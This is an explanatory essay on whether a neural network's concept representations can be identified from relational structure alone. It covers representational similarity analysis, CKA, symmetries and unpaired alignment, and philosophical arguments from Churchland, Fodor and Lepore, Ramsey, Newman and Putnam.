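# Can concept representations in neural networks be identified beyond their relational structure?

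## What it means to say that a feature represents a concept

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Programmers choose a training procedure instead of writing the network's rules themselves. The procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that govern how strongly one layer affects the next) until the outputs are good enough, but it doesn't explain how the finished network works. Interpretability researchers try to explain this. Those in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside the network and often report their findings as claims about meaning, such as that one pattern of numbers stands for "dog", another for "refusal", and another for "deception".

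Much of the evidence for such claims concerns which of a network's internal states lie close together and which lie far apart. This pattern of similarities and distances, without the names of the states, is the network's relational structure. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a structure can settle what any single state in it is about. The corresponding technical question is when a state is identifiable, meaning that the stated evidence and assumptions allow only one answer about what it represents.

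### A state and what it is about

For a given input, each part of a network produces a list of numbers called its activation. A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for something. It may be a single neuron, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers more often look for directions, which are weighted mixtures of many neurons. They measure how strongly a direction is present in an activation by taking the dot product of the two, which means multiplying each neuron's number by its weight in the direction and adding up the results.

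Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of an interpretability claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field. Suppose a neuron in a language model is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and researchers can push the model's output towards or away from blue-related ideas by turning the neuron up or down. Barez, Wu and colleagues would then say that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue.

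Even in this tidy case, a neuron that activates on the word "blue" might represent the colour or the four-letter word, which also appears in "feeling blue". If the neuron's effect on the output is to bring up skies and seas, that would be evidence for the colour, as would activation on "azure". But deciding how much weight to give each observation already requires some view of what representation is.

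Researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two well-known interpretability papers. In one, by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are "connected by weights", which means they are inside the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to the dog. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that philosophers call the internal state that carries the information the vehicle, and what that state is about the content. The content may be an object, a property, a category or perhaps a whole fact. It is simplest to use "feature" only for the vehicle and "content" for what it is about.

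A researcher can know a great deal about a vehicle (its layer, its direction, which inputs activate it) and still be wrong about its content. Williams and colleagues write that, for philosophers, a representation has the function of encoding information about something outside the system and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. Many published claims do not meet this condition. Under this definition, an activation that rises and falls with the presence of dogs does not represent dogs if nothing later in the network uses it. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They also warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests is not necessarily the only place where the model encodes refusal.

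### Comparing two systems by their similarities

It is hard to compare how two networks represent things by matching their neurons. Neuron 17 in one network has no special relation to neuron 17 in the other, and the networks may not even have the same number of neurons. Neuroscientists had the same problem comparing brain recordings with computer models. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the similarities among activations instead of the activations themselves. The method, known as RSA, has three steps.

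First, show both systems the same inputs and record the activation that each input produces. Take four photographs, of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck. Next, for each system separately, compute how similar every pair of activations is and enter the results in a table. There are several measures to choose from, among them the dot product, the correlation between the two lists of numbers, and ordinary distance (in which case the table holds dissimilarities). For the first network the table might look like this:

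| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The table is symmetric and every input is perfectly similar to itself, so only six of the sixteen cells carry information, one for each pair of different photographs. The last step is to correlate the six numbers from one network with the corresponding six from the other. If the second network gives 0.9 for cat–dog and for car–truck and 0.2 for every other pair, the correlation is 1, because a uniform shift or rescaling doesn't affect correlation. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlation, which compares only how the two tables order the pairs.

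Machine-learning researchers often use a relative of RSA called centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Write one network's activations as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract from every column its average. The dot products between all pairs of rows form a similarity table K = XXᵀ. The other network's activations, Y, give L = YYᵀ in the same way. Then, in the common linear version,

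CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all cells. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables if one reads each of them as a single long list. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional. As *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points out, RSA and linear CKA are in essence the same exercise, a comparison of XXᵀ with YYᵀ. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could tell which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another that had started training from different random weights, where earlier measures failed.

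Both methods discard information about the values of individual neurons. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons, and its activation is (4, 3) for the cat and (3, 4) for the dog. The dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Rotating the whole space by a quarter turn sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the cat becomes (−3, 4) and the dog (−4, 3). Every neuron now has a different value for both animals, but the dot product is still 12 + 12 = 24. The same holds for any rotation, because a rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reflections and reorderings of the neurons satisfy the same condition. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that if the table stays the same, so does any score computed from it.

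*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) builds on the classical result that two sets of activations have the same table of dot products only if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The table therefore determines everything about the arrangement of the points except how it is rotated or reflected.

Researchers usually want to discard that orientation, because a later layer can undo a rotation by rotating its own weights, which leaves the network's behavior unchanged. They do not want to discard much more, however. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that also ignores arbitrary stretching gives practically every representation the same score once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. Orientation also sometimes matters. Barez and colleagues distinguish the residual stream,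 the running total to which each layer of a modern language model adds its results and where no single axis is special, from hidden layers that apply a separate nonlinear operation to each neuron. Individual neurons matter to the computation in those hidden layers, and a table that ignores rotation does not capture this.

Similarity tables can also differ between codes that carry the same information. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth describe four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions a quarter turn apart. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle φ, a suitably adjusted weighted sum of the neurons still recovers the input perfectly. But the similarity between two inputs at right angles to each other is sin φ × cos φ, which rises from 0 at φ = 0 to 0.5 at φ = 45 degrees. The codes do equally well on any task that treats all directions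 alike, yet RSA would score them as different. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two systems carry different information.

### The rows come already paired

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call the use of similarity tables a "trick" that spares the researcher from matching the units of one system with those of the other. The trick works only because the researcher has already matched the inputs. Row two is the dog in both tables because the same photograph of a dog went into both systems. In this debate's terms, the row is anchored, meaning that it has a known tie to something outside the structure. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a review covering cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, describe such paired data as the typical arrangement for measuring how well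 two systems agree.

In the four-photograph example, the correlation depends heavily on how inputs are paired across the two networks. Suppose someone accidentally swaps the dog and car rows in the second network's files. The two high similarities now fall on cat–car and dog–truck, and the correlation with the first network's table drops from 1 to −0.5, though neither network has changed. The standard significance test for RSA relies on this effect. It shuffles the input labels of one table many times and checks whether the real pairing gives a higher correlation than the shuffled ones.

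So a high RSA or CKA score is evidence about relational structure given a pairing that the experimenter supplied. This matters because researchers commonly use paired scores to support the claim that separately trained networks converge on one structure. Recovering the pairing when nobody supplies it (unpaired alignment) is a different and harder task, and the table above shows why.

### When a table can be rearranged without changing

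The second network's four labels can be ordered in 24 ways. Sixteen of these orders lower the correlation to −0.5. The other eight leave it at 1, but only one of them assigns every label correctly.

A one-to-one matching between the items of two structures that preserves every relation is an isomorphism. A rearrangement of a structure's own items that leaves every relation unchanged is a symmetry; Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, define it for similarity tables as a relabelling under which every entry stays the same. The table of two animals and two vehicles has these eight:

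- leave everything in place;
- swap cat with dog;
- swap car with truck;
- make both of those swaps;
- exchange cat with car and dog with truck;
- exchange cat with truck and dog with car;
- move cat to car, car to dog, dog to truck and truck to cat;
- run that last cycle backwards.

The first four map each animal to an animal, while the others map every animal to a vehicle. The table doesn't show this difference because, without the names, a pair of similar vehicles looks the same as a pair of similar animals.

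Applying any symmetry of the first system before a correct isomorphism between two systems gives another isomorphism that fits equally well. The number of perfect matchings therefore equals the number of symmetries, which is eight here. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) proves the corresponding result for continuous spaces of representations, where an isomorphism must preserve the distances between points and the density of the data. Under its assumptions, the correct matching is identifiable if and only if the data have no symmetry except the one that moves nothing.

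A better algorithm cannot choose among perfect matchings, and more measurements of the same kind cannot either. Xu and Kanan give colours as an example. In a model that places hue on a circle, nine evenly spaced hues of equal saturation and brightness can all move one step round without altering a single similarity, and further evenly spaced hues on the same circle leave it just as symmetric. What helps is irregularity. Suppose that finer measurement of the four photographs makes all six similarities different:

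| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| truck | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Only the rearrangement that moves nothing now preserves the table. Someone who received the same table from a second network, with rows in an unknown order, could work out the matching by hand. The entry 0.8 picks out a pair, and 0.7 picks out the other two. The entry 0.3 joins one member of each pair, and those two must match the dog and the truck of the first network. The cat and the car are then the ones left over. (With noisy measurements the six numbers would have to differ by more than the noise, or they might as well be tied.)

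But the numbers alone don't identify which item is the dog. The row and column labels come from the person who chose the photographs. If they were replaced with 1, 2, 3 and 4, a reader could tell that items 1 and 2 are the most alike and that item 2 is closer to item 4 than to item 3, but not whether any item has fur or wheels. Four musical instruments, such as a violin, a viola, a trumpet and a trombone, could in principle yield the same six numbers.

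### Three questions about identity

To "identify" a representation can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one while claiming another.

One is the matching question of which item in one system corresponds to which item in another. Only the second table gives a complete answer. Matching requires no human vocabulary, so two networks could match item for item on distinctions that nobody has a word for.

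Another is the naming question, which is what human word fits an item. Matching two systems can name the items in one only if the items in the other already have names. For example, if the second system is a person's judgements of how alike various animals and vehicles are, and the researcher knows which items each judgement concerned, then a successful match labels the network's items. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the naming question in a network that reads handwritten digits. It scrambles the neurons and tests whether an output neuron's position among the others is enough to tell which digit, from 0 to 9, it stands for. The naming question may also have no good answer. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, and they allow for concepts with no natural human description.

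The content question is what in the world an item is about. It is easily confused with the naming question because we usually state a content by giving a word. Suppose an image classifier has a direction that is active for every photograph of a dog in a test set and for no other photograph in it. "Dog" is then the best label on that evidence. But if the dogs were the only fluffy things in the test set, the direction may be about fluffy-looking things instead, a possibility that *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* raises. A second classifier trained on similar photographs might have a matching direction with the same flaw. The two directions would be correctly matched and the label would be useful, but both classifiers might still misclassify a woolly rug as a dog.

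Relations among a network's representations may still bear on what they represent, provided they correspond to relations outside the network. A street map represents a particular town partly because distances on the map correspond to distances in the town. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that the two sets of relations can differ in kind as long as they share a pattern, so distances between activations could mirror social ties or causal links. But a table of similarities among activations describes only the network's side of this correspondence. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that methods based on such tables leave open how to assess whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

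## The case that relations are enough

Structuralists hold that a representation's place in a relational structure fixes its content. Four photographs and four musical instruments may fit the same table of six similarities, but a structuralist can reply that six numbers are far too few to fix content. A person's concept of a dog is related to the concepts of cats, wolves, fur, barking, leads and vets, and to thousands of others, and no concept of a violin has anything like the same relations. If that is right, a large enough table will fit the photographs but not the instruments. Structuralists differ mainly over which relations count. Some use distances between activations, some inferences between thoughts, and others similarities between experiences.

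### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed the best-known version of this view for neural networks. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2009) says that philosophers need a criterion for mapping one person's concepts onto another's in a way that preserves their meaning. His answer relies on activation space, where each activation is a point and each concept corresponds to a region. Two concepts are similar in content to the extent that their regions are close together. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who argued against the view throughout the 1990s, called it state-space semantics.

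*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) describes Churchland's example of a space for faces. A simplified version has three dimensions, and a face's position along one of them might represent the width of its nose. Churchland thought the real human space probably has at least twenty dimensions. If the dimensions are the right ones, faces that look alike to people should lie close together in it.

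Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, note in the view's favour that it explains why people tend to agree about what resembles what, why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others. Churchland also considered how a network relates to the world. Townsend (2023), whose thesis *Representation in Neural Networks* tests these ideas on small networks, reads him as holding that the relations among a trained network's states mirror relations in the domain it deals with. *Harper's Fishing Nets*, a review of Churchland's book *Plato's Camera*, describes his later theory in similar terms, with the brain learning high-dimensional maps of features of the world. A state would then be about whatever occupies the matching place in the domain.

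### Do the dimensions need contents of their own?

Fodor and Lepore argue that distance in a space measures similarity of content only if the dimensions already stand for the right properties. If one dimension of the face space stood for the body weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, closeness in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. Position in some further space can't determine what a dimension stands for, because we would then have to ask what the dimensions of that space stand for, and so on without end. Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to have settled on causal links to the world as the answer. They reply that if links to red things can make a dimension about redness, links to dogs could just as well make the concept of a dog about dogs, and the concept's position in the space would not be needed to explain what it is about.

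Comparisons between people face the same difficulty. In a passage from their 1992 book that Laakso and Cottrell quote, Fodor and Lepore point out that two concepts can occupy similar positions only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. Churchland had hoped to rely on similarity of meaning alone, but it seems he first needs the dimensions to have the same meaning.

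Laakso and Cottrell replied by ignoring the dimensions. They argue that if closeness captures content, then points in two different spaces represent the same thing exactly when they have the same set of distances to other points in their own spaces. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the dimensions mean or how many there are. Their method for comparing two networks was in effect RSA with ordinary distances, ten years before the paper by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini.

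Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on colour in 1998 and published a journal version of the work in 2000. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they thought of as the sensory systems of four species. Three of the encodings used measurements of the sample's light at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave the network only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so the number still carried some information about the category. For each encoding, they trained five networks from different random weights, all with three hidden units (the neurons between input and output).

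Networks with the same encoding ended up with similar distances among their hidden activations, with every correlation above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings of the light were all above 0.8, while those between these networks and the list-number networks were somewhat lower. A second set of experiments varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The others still had similar distances when they shared an encoding, with an average correlation of 0.934. These distances correlated much more weakly with the distances among the inputs (0.23 on average for the light measurements and 0.33 for the list numbers), so the networks had not simply copied the inputs' structure.

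The agreement across encodings is weaker evidence than it looks. Before any training, the distances between samples were already almost identical in the decimal and bump inputs, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the list numbers amounted to a really different sensory system, and in the second set of experiments networks that used them correlated with the light-based networks at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low correlation to shorter training, and they may be right. All the networks also learned the same five labels, and training a network to give one answer for every red sample tends to make its representations of those samples more similar, however the input is encoded.

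Townsend extended the method to a much broader range of networks. Those that categorised colours developed consistent structures, which also matched human judgements of colour similarity. But those that categorised faces could arrange the same categories differently, so a shared task doesn't guarantee a shared structure.

Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's work as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who were not persuaded. They point out that the dimensions of a network's activation space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of Churchland's face space are properties such as nose width. They argue that Laakso and Cottrell had at best explained how two creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, and that nobody had given a reason to think similar brain states have similar contents.

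Fodor and Lepore also imagine two people who agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them has a further dimension, for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. Surely their concepts of a rock differ, although they match on every dimension the two people share.

The distance method can handle this case. Suppose that both people put rocks and bricks at the same point for hardness, darkness and weight, but the second person puts rocks at 1 for animacy and bricks at 0. The distance from rock to brick is then 0 for one person and 1 for the other, so the comparison reveals a difference. It can't reveal that the extra dimension concerns animacy, because the distances would be the same if the dimension stood for price. A structuralist has to answer that price could not take the place of animacy in a large enough space, since expensive things and animate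 things are not related to everything else in the same way. The structure would then determine what the dimension means. Much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

### From distances to roles

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content could replace sameness of content, however similarity is measured. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like one without a tiger, but an animal needs to respond to them differently.

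These examples count against theories that use only distance. "Dead" and "comatose" may lie close together in a space but support different conclusions, since a man in a coma may wake up. So a structuralist can count inferences among the relations that fix content. Conceptual role semantics does this by holding that a concept's content depends on the part it plays in a person's thinking.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They were answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people talking on land. The octopus might use the word "coconut" correctly and still be unable to pick out a coconut. They concluded that a system cannot acquire meaning from text alone, because text does not supply reference, the connection between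 words and the things they apply to.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference doesn't determine people's concepts either. A country could make postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. No physical feature seems necessary, and nobody who knows the word has considered all the possible cases. Very roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept of a stamp depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with one. Similarly, the equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and most people who understand it can say little about what forces ultimately are.

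If this is correct, researchers who want to know what a language model means by a word should examine how its internal states relate to one another. Its architecture and training data would not settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill cite several findings that the relations inside such models resemble human ones. Abdou and colleagues showed that a model trained on text can recover key parts of the geometry of colour space. Patel and Pavlick showed that language models can align their structure with the real one after a few examples that tie words to what they describe. This suggests that the models had most of the relations right, but because those examples are anchors, it doesn't show that relations alone would have been enough.

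Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They grant that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. But they also write that "possessing the appropriate relationships allows you to determine the reference". This claim is much stronger than saying that relations contribute to meaning, and interpretability researchers would need it to infer the contents of a network's representations from its structure.

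### Experience and the visual cortex

Holger Lyre, a philosopher at the University of Magdeburg, applies structuralism to conscious experience. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (2022), which builds on his joint paper with Sascha Fink and Lukas Kob, *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (2021), assumes that an experience's place in the structure of experiences fully determines which experience it is, and that the structure of neural activity mirrors that structure. According to Lyre's *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* (2024), a particular shade of red is what it is because of how much it differs from every other shade. This rules out the scenario in an old thought experiment, where one person's red looks like another's green although all the relations among their colours are the same.

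His argument starts from the senses. Light, sound and chemicals all end up as the same kind of thing in the nervous system, namely trains of electrical spikes. When a photon strikes the retina, it changes the membrane of a receptor, and a cascade of further changes may then make a nerve cell fire. Only the change gets through, and inside the nervous system it consists of differences in the rate or timing of spikes. The intrinsic nature of the light stays outside. So the brain has only relations to work with. (An artificial network is in much the same position, since it receives numbers whatever they are measurements of.)

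This seems right about what reaches the brain, but it leaves open whether the causal route from the light to the spikes helps determine what the spikes are about. Lyre sees a threat in the mathematician Max Newman's objection that any structure can be found in any collection with enough members, and he tries to answer it by appealing to relations in space and time. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler and Doerig (2024) argue that any structuralist account of consciousness must also include the computational context of an activation space, because this context determines what the space's dimensions are and hence the content of the experience. Their argument partly concedes Fodor and Lepore's complaint that distances do not determine what the dimensions mean.

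Some of the most direct evidence for the structuralist picture comes from recordings inside human brains. For *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex*, Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2025) worked with 19 patients who had electrodes in their brains for the diagnosis of epilepsy. The patients looked at pictures of faces, houses, tools, animals and other things while 244 electrode contacts in high-level visual areas recorded the combined activity of nearby neurons. The researchers then asked what it takes to turn one patient's activations into another's, and compared three answers:

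- Pair up the two patients' contacts one to one. This should be enough if people share the activity patterns themselves.
- Rotate one patient's activation space, which preserves the angles between activations. This should be enough if people share the relations but not the patterns.
- Apply any linear transformation, including stretching, which need not preserve the angles.

For each pair of patients, they fitted the transformation on some of the pictures and tested it on the rest. Pairing contacts yielded only a small similarity between patients, while rotation yielded a much larger one across all the categories of picture. The unrestricted linear transformation necessarily did best on the pictures used for fitting, because it has the most freedom, but it did worse than rotation on new pictures in nine of twelve comparisons.

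Lipman and colleagues conclude that a percept's distances from other percepts define its content. I think the recordings support something weaker. The contacts were in different places in different patients, and each contact pools the activity of many neurons, so a poor match between contacts doesn't rule out that brains share patterns at a finer scale. The researchers also fitted the rotation on responses already paired by picture. Above all, someone who believes that causes fix content would expect much the same result, because people who live among the same faces and houses could acquire both the same contents and the same relations from them. Still, structuralism could have failed this test, and would be in serious trouble if people who see pictures alike had shared no relations among their responses.

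### Letting a term mean whatever fits

Philosophers have a general method for getting from relations to meanings. It is called Ramsification, after Frank Ramsey, who devised its central step in the 1920s, and David Lewis later turned it into a way of defining terms. Start by writing down everything that a theory says about the terms in question. A tiny theory of the post might say that people pay for stamps and stick them on letters, and that the post office then delivers the letters. Next, replace "stamps" and "letters" with variables:

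There are x and y such that people pay for x and stick x on y, and the post office then delivers y.

Then let "stamps" mean whatever takes the place of x, and "letters" whatever takes the place of y. In symbols, let T(t₁, …, tₙ) be the theory, where t₁ to tₙ are the terms to define. Replacing these terms with variables gives ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ), and each tᵢ names the i-th member of the only sequence of things that makes T true. Each definition mentions the other terms, but this is no more circular than a pair of simultaneous equations, because the method solves for all the terms at once.

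The tiny theory doesn't yet have a unique solution, because stickers for registered mail also fit the place of x. One would have to add more, for example that the price of x rises with the weight of y. Lewis's original version required a unique solution, so if several sequences of things made the theory true, its terms named nothing.

A lot depends on which words keep their ordinary meanings. In the example, "people", "pay" and "deliver" did, so they served as anchors. For a neural network, one might keep the descriptions of its inputs and outputs and replace only the names of its internal states. A conceptual role theory that includes perception and action in a concept's role would do something like this. So would a researcher who searches a network for a direction that obeys the logic of truth, or for states that are related as preferences are. The strictest structuralist keeps no such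 words, which leaves a description like a similarity table without its labels, and the contents have to come from whatever fits it.

The case that relations are enough depends on the premise that only one assignment of contents fits a rich enough structure. This premise would be false if the same contents fit the structure in more than one arrangement, or if entirely different contents fit it.

Some mathematics supports structuralists on rearrangements. If the similarities between pairs of items are all different, as in the later version of the four photographs example, no rearrangement of three or more items leaves them all unchanged. Such a rearrangement would have to send every pair to itself. Any two pairs that contain the dog have only the dog in common, so the dog has to stay where it is, and the same argument applies to every other item. Exact ties are unlikely in a large table of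 real measurements, though noise can still hide small differences.

But a structure can be large and still be symmetric. Piantadosi and Hill say that the symbol AND means conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with TRUE and FALSE. If we remove the names and call the two values A and B, the operation yields A when both inputs are A, and yields B in every other case. If A is TRUE, this is AND. If A is FALSE, it is OR, which yields FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. Adding NOT doesn't settle which reading is right, because NOT exchanges the two values on either one. Even adding every other operation of two-valued logic would preserve the symmetry. A relation to something outside the logic would break it, such as the fact that people mostly assert sentences they take to be TRUE.

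Two networks that deal with unrelated subject matter, yet have relational structures that match item for item, would refute the premise about different contents. Experiments that recover labels from structure alone would support it. But a structuralist could always reply that the matching structures weren't rich enough, which would make the premise untestable. To avoid this, structuralists must say in advance which relations count and how many are enough. Laakso and Cottrell at least name the relations, so a pair of networks with the same distances and different contents would refute their version. Piantadosi and Hill allow so much into a concept's role, including reference, that a defender could nearly always find one more relation to appeal to.

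## The case that relations leave the concept open

In 1928 Max Newman argued that if any relation may count, then learning that some things have a certain structure tells us little more than how many of them there are. A structuralist who specifies in advance which relations count avoids this objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about language, concluding that a complete list of true sentences wouldn't settle what their words refer to. Part of the problem disappears for neural networks, because interpretability researchers measure the relations they describe.

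### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell asked what people can know about the parts of the world they don't perceive. He assumed that different perceptions have different causes. If one note sounds higher than another, something must differ in what reached the ear, and the causes of rising notes must form a series of their own. Russell concluded that we can know the structure of these causes but not what they are like in themselves. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) compares this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

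Newman found the idea attractive, partly because Russell had defined structure precisely. Russell counted two systems as having the same structure if there is an isomorphism between them. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

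The trouble is Russell's claim that we know nothing but structure. He can't say which relation holds among the unperceived things, so he can say only that there is some relation among them with a structure W. Suppose that W is the pattern of acquaintance among four people, one of whom knows the other three, who are strangers to one another. Now take any four things, such as a teaspoon, the Moon, a postage stamp and Lake Geneva, and proceed as follows:

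1. Pair the well-connected person with the teaspoon, and the three strangers with the other things in any order.
2. List the pairs of people who know each other, and replace each person with the matching thing. This gives teaspoon–Moon, teaspoon–stamp and teaspoon–lake.
3. Let S be the relation that holds within these three pairs and no others.

S has the structure W. The last step can't fail, because in Russell's logic a relation is just the collection of pairs it holds between. Four things form six pairs, and a mutual relation may or may not hold within each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such relations, one for every possible pattern. The same method works for a table of similarities, since one can assign 0.8 to the teaspoon and the Moon, 0.1 to the teaspoon and the stamp, and so on.

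So any collection of the right size has the structure W with respect to some relation. Newman concludes that if we know only that there is such a relation, we know nothing about the unperceived world except that it exists and, in theory, how many things it contains.

A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces the terms to be defined with variables, but usually keeps the theory's words for observable things. Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, shows that such a sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that gets the observations right and contains the right number of unobserved things. People often overstate this result, and *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) criticizes philosophers who take Newman to have shown that a Ramsey sentence specifies only how many things exist.

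A claim about hidden organisation has very little content if it specifies only a pattern of relations. Suppose a researcher claims that a chess program has internal states related to one another as a plan is to its steps. If this means only that some relation or other has that pattern, it is true of every program with enough internal states, including one that picks its moves at random. Adding that the program must play certain moves would rule out the random one, but it would constrain only the program's behaviour. To describe the program's organisation, the researcher has to name a relation, such as one state causing another.

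### Putnam's reshuffled words

Newman argued against a theory that left its relations unnamed, but Putnam's argument, published in 1980 and 1981, applies to a language whose relations all have names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates it with three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. The first column below gives the intended meanings, but all three columns make every sentence true.

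| Expression | Intended | Reshuffled | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin | 3 |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt | 5 |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell | 4 |
| "is Jamaican" | applies to Bolt and Powell | applies to Gatlin and Bolt | applies to odd numbers |

In the reshuffled column, "Bolt is Jamaican" is true because "Bolt" refers to Gatlin and "is Jamaican" now applies to him.

*The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* gives the general method for reinterpreting a language, using any rearrangement f of all the things the language talks about. A name that referred to x now refers to f(x), and a predicate that held between x and y now holds between f(x) and f(y) instead. Then "a is taller than b" is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one. The same holds for longer sentences, including those with "every" and "some", because f only moves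 things around and leaves none out.

Such schemes can't be excluded by considering how the truth of a sentence would vary if the world were different. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, recount Putnam's example. In possible worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, let "cat*" refer to cherries and "mat*" to trees. In worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, let them refer to cats and mats. In all other worlds, let both refer to quarks. Then "a cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat. Abbott and Hauser point out that, on any theory of meaning, the conditions under which sentences are true don't determine what the words in them refer to.

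Putnam's reshuffling changes what the relations mean as well as what the names refer to, whereas a symmetry moves the items and leaves the relations' meanings fixed. The table of four photographs in which all six similarities differ has no symmetry, but Putnam could still let "cat" refer to the truck and "dog" to the car, as long as he also reassigned "similar to degree 0.8" to whatever pairs would make the table come out true. Adding sentences can't prevent this, however many are added, although finer measurements can remove a symmetry.

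The natural response is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just adding more theory". If we add the causal theory of reference to the list of true sentences, a new scheme can reinterpret "cause" as well. The philosopher David Lewis replied that the world itself limits what words can refer to, regardless of what anyone has written about it. Lewis seems clearly right about causes in a network. A photograph of a dog changes the activations whether or not anyone has stated a theory of reference, and however we interpret the word "cause". It is less clear that causes give a state only one content. A state that both dogs and foxes set off might be about dogs or about either animal, an ambiguity philosophers call the disjunction problem.

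### Which relations to allow

Newman anticipated the reply that S is not a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But if we know at least one structure that the four things have, we can name them by their places in it. Suppose we call the teaspoon a and the others α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then holds within exactly the three required pairs. This relation is trivial, but it isn't fictitious in Newman's sense. The defender now has to separate important relations from trivial ones, knowing only which things each relation relates. Newman thought importance would then have to be one of the world's basic qualities, which he found absurd.

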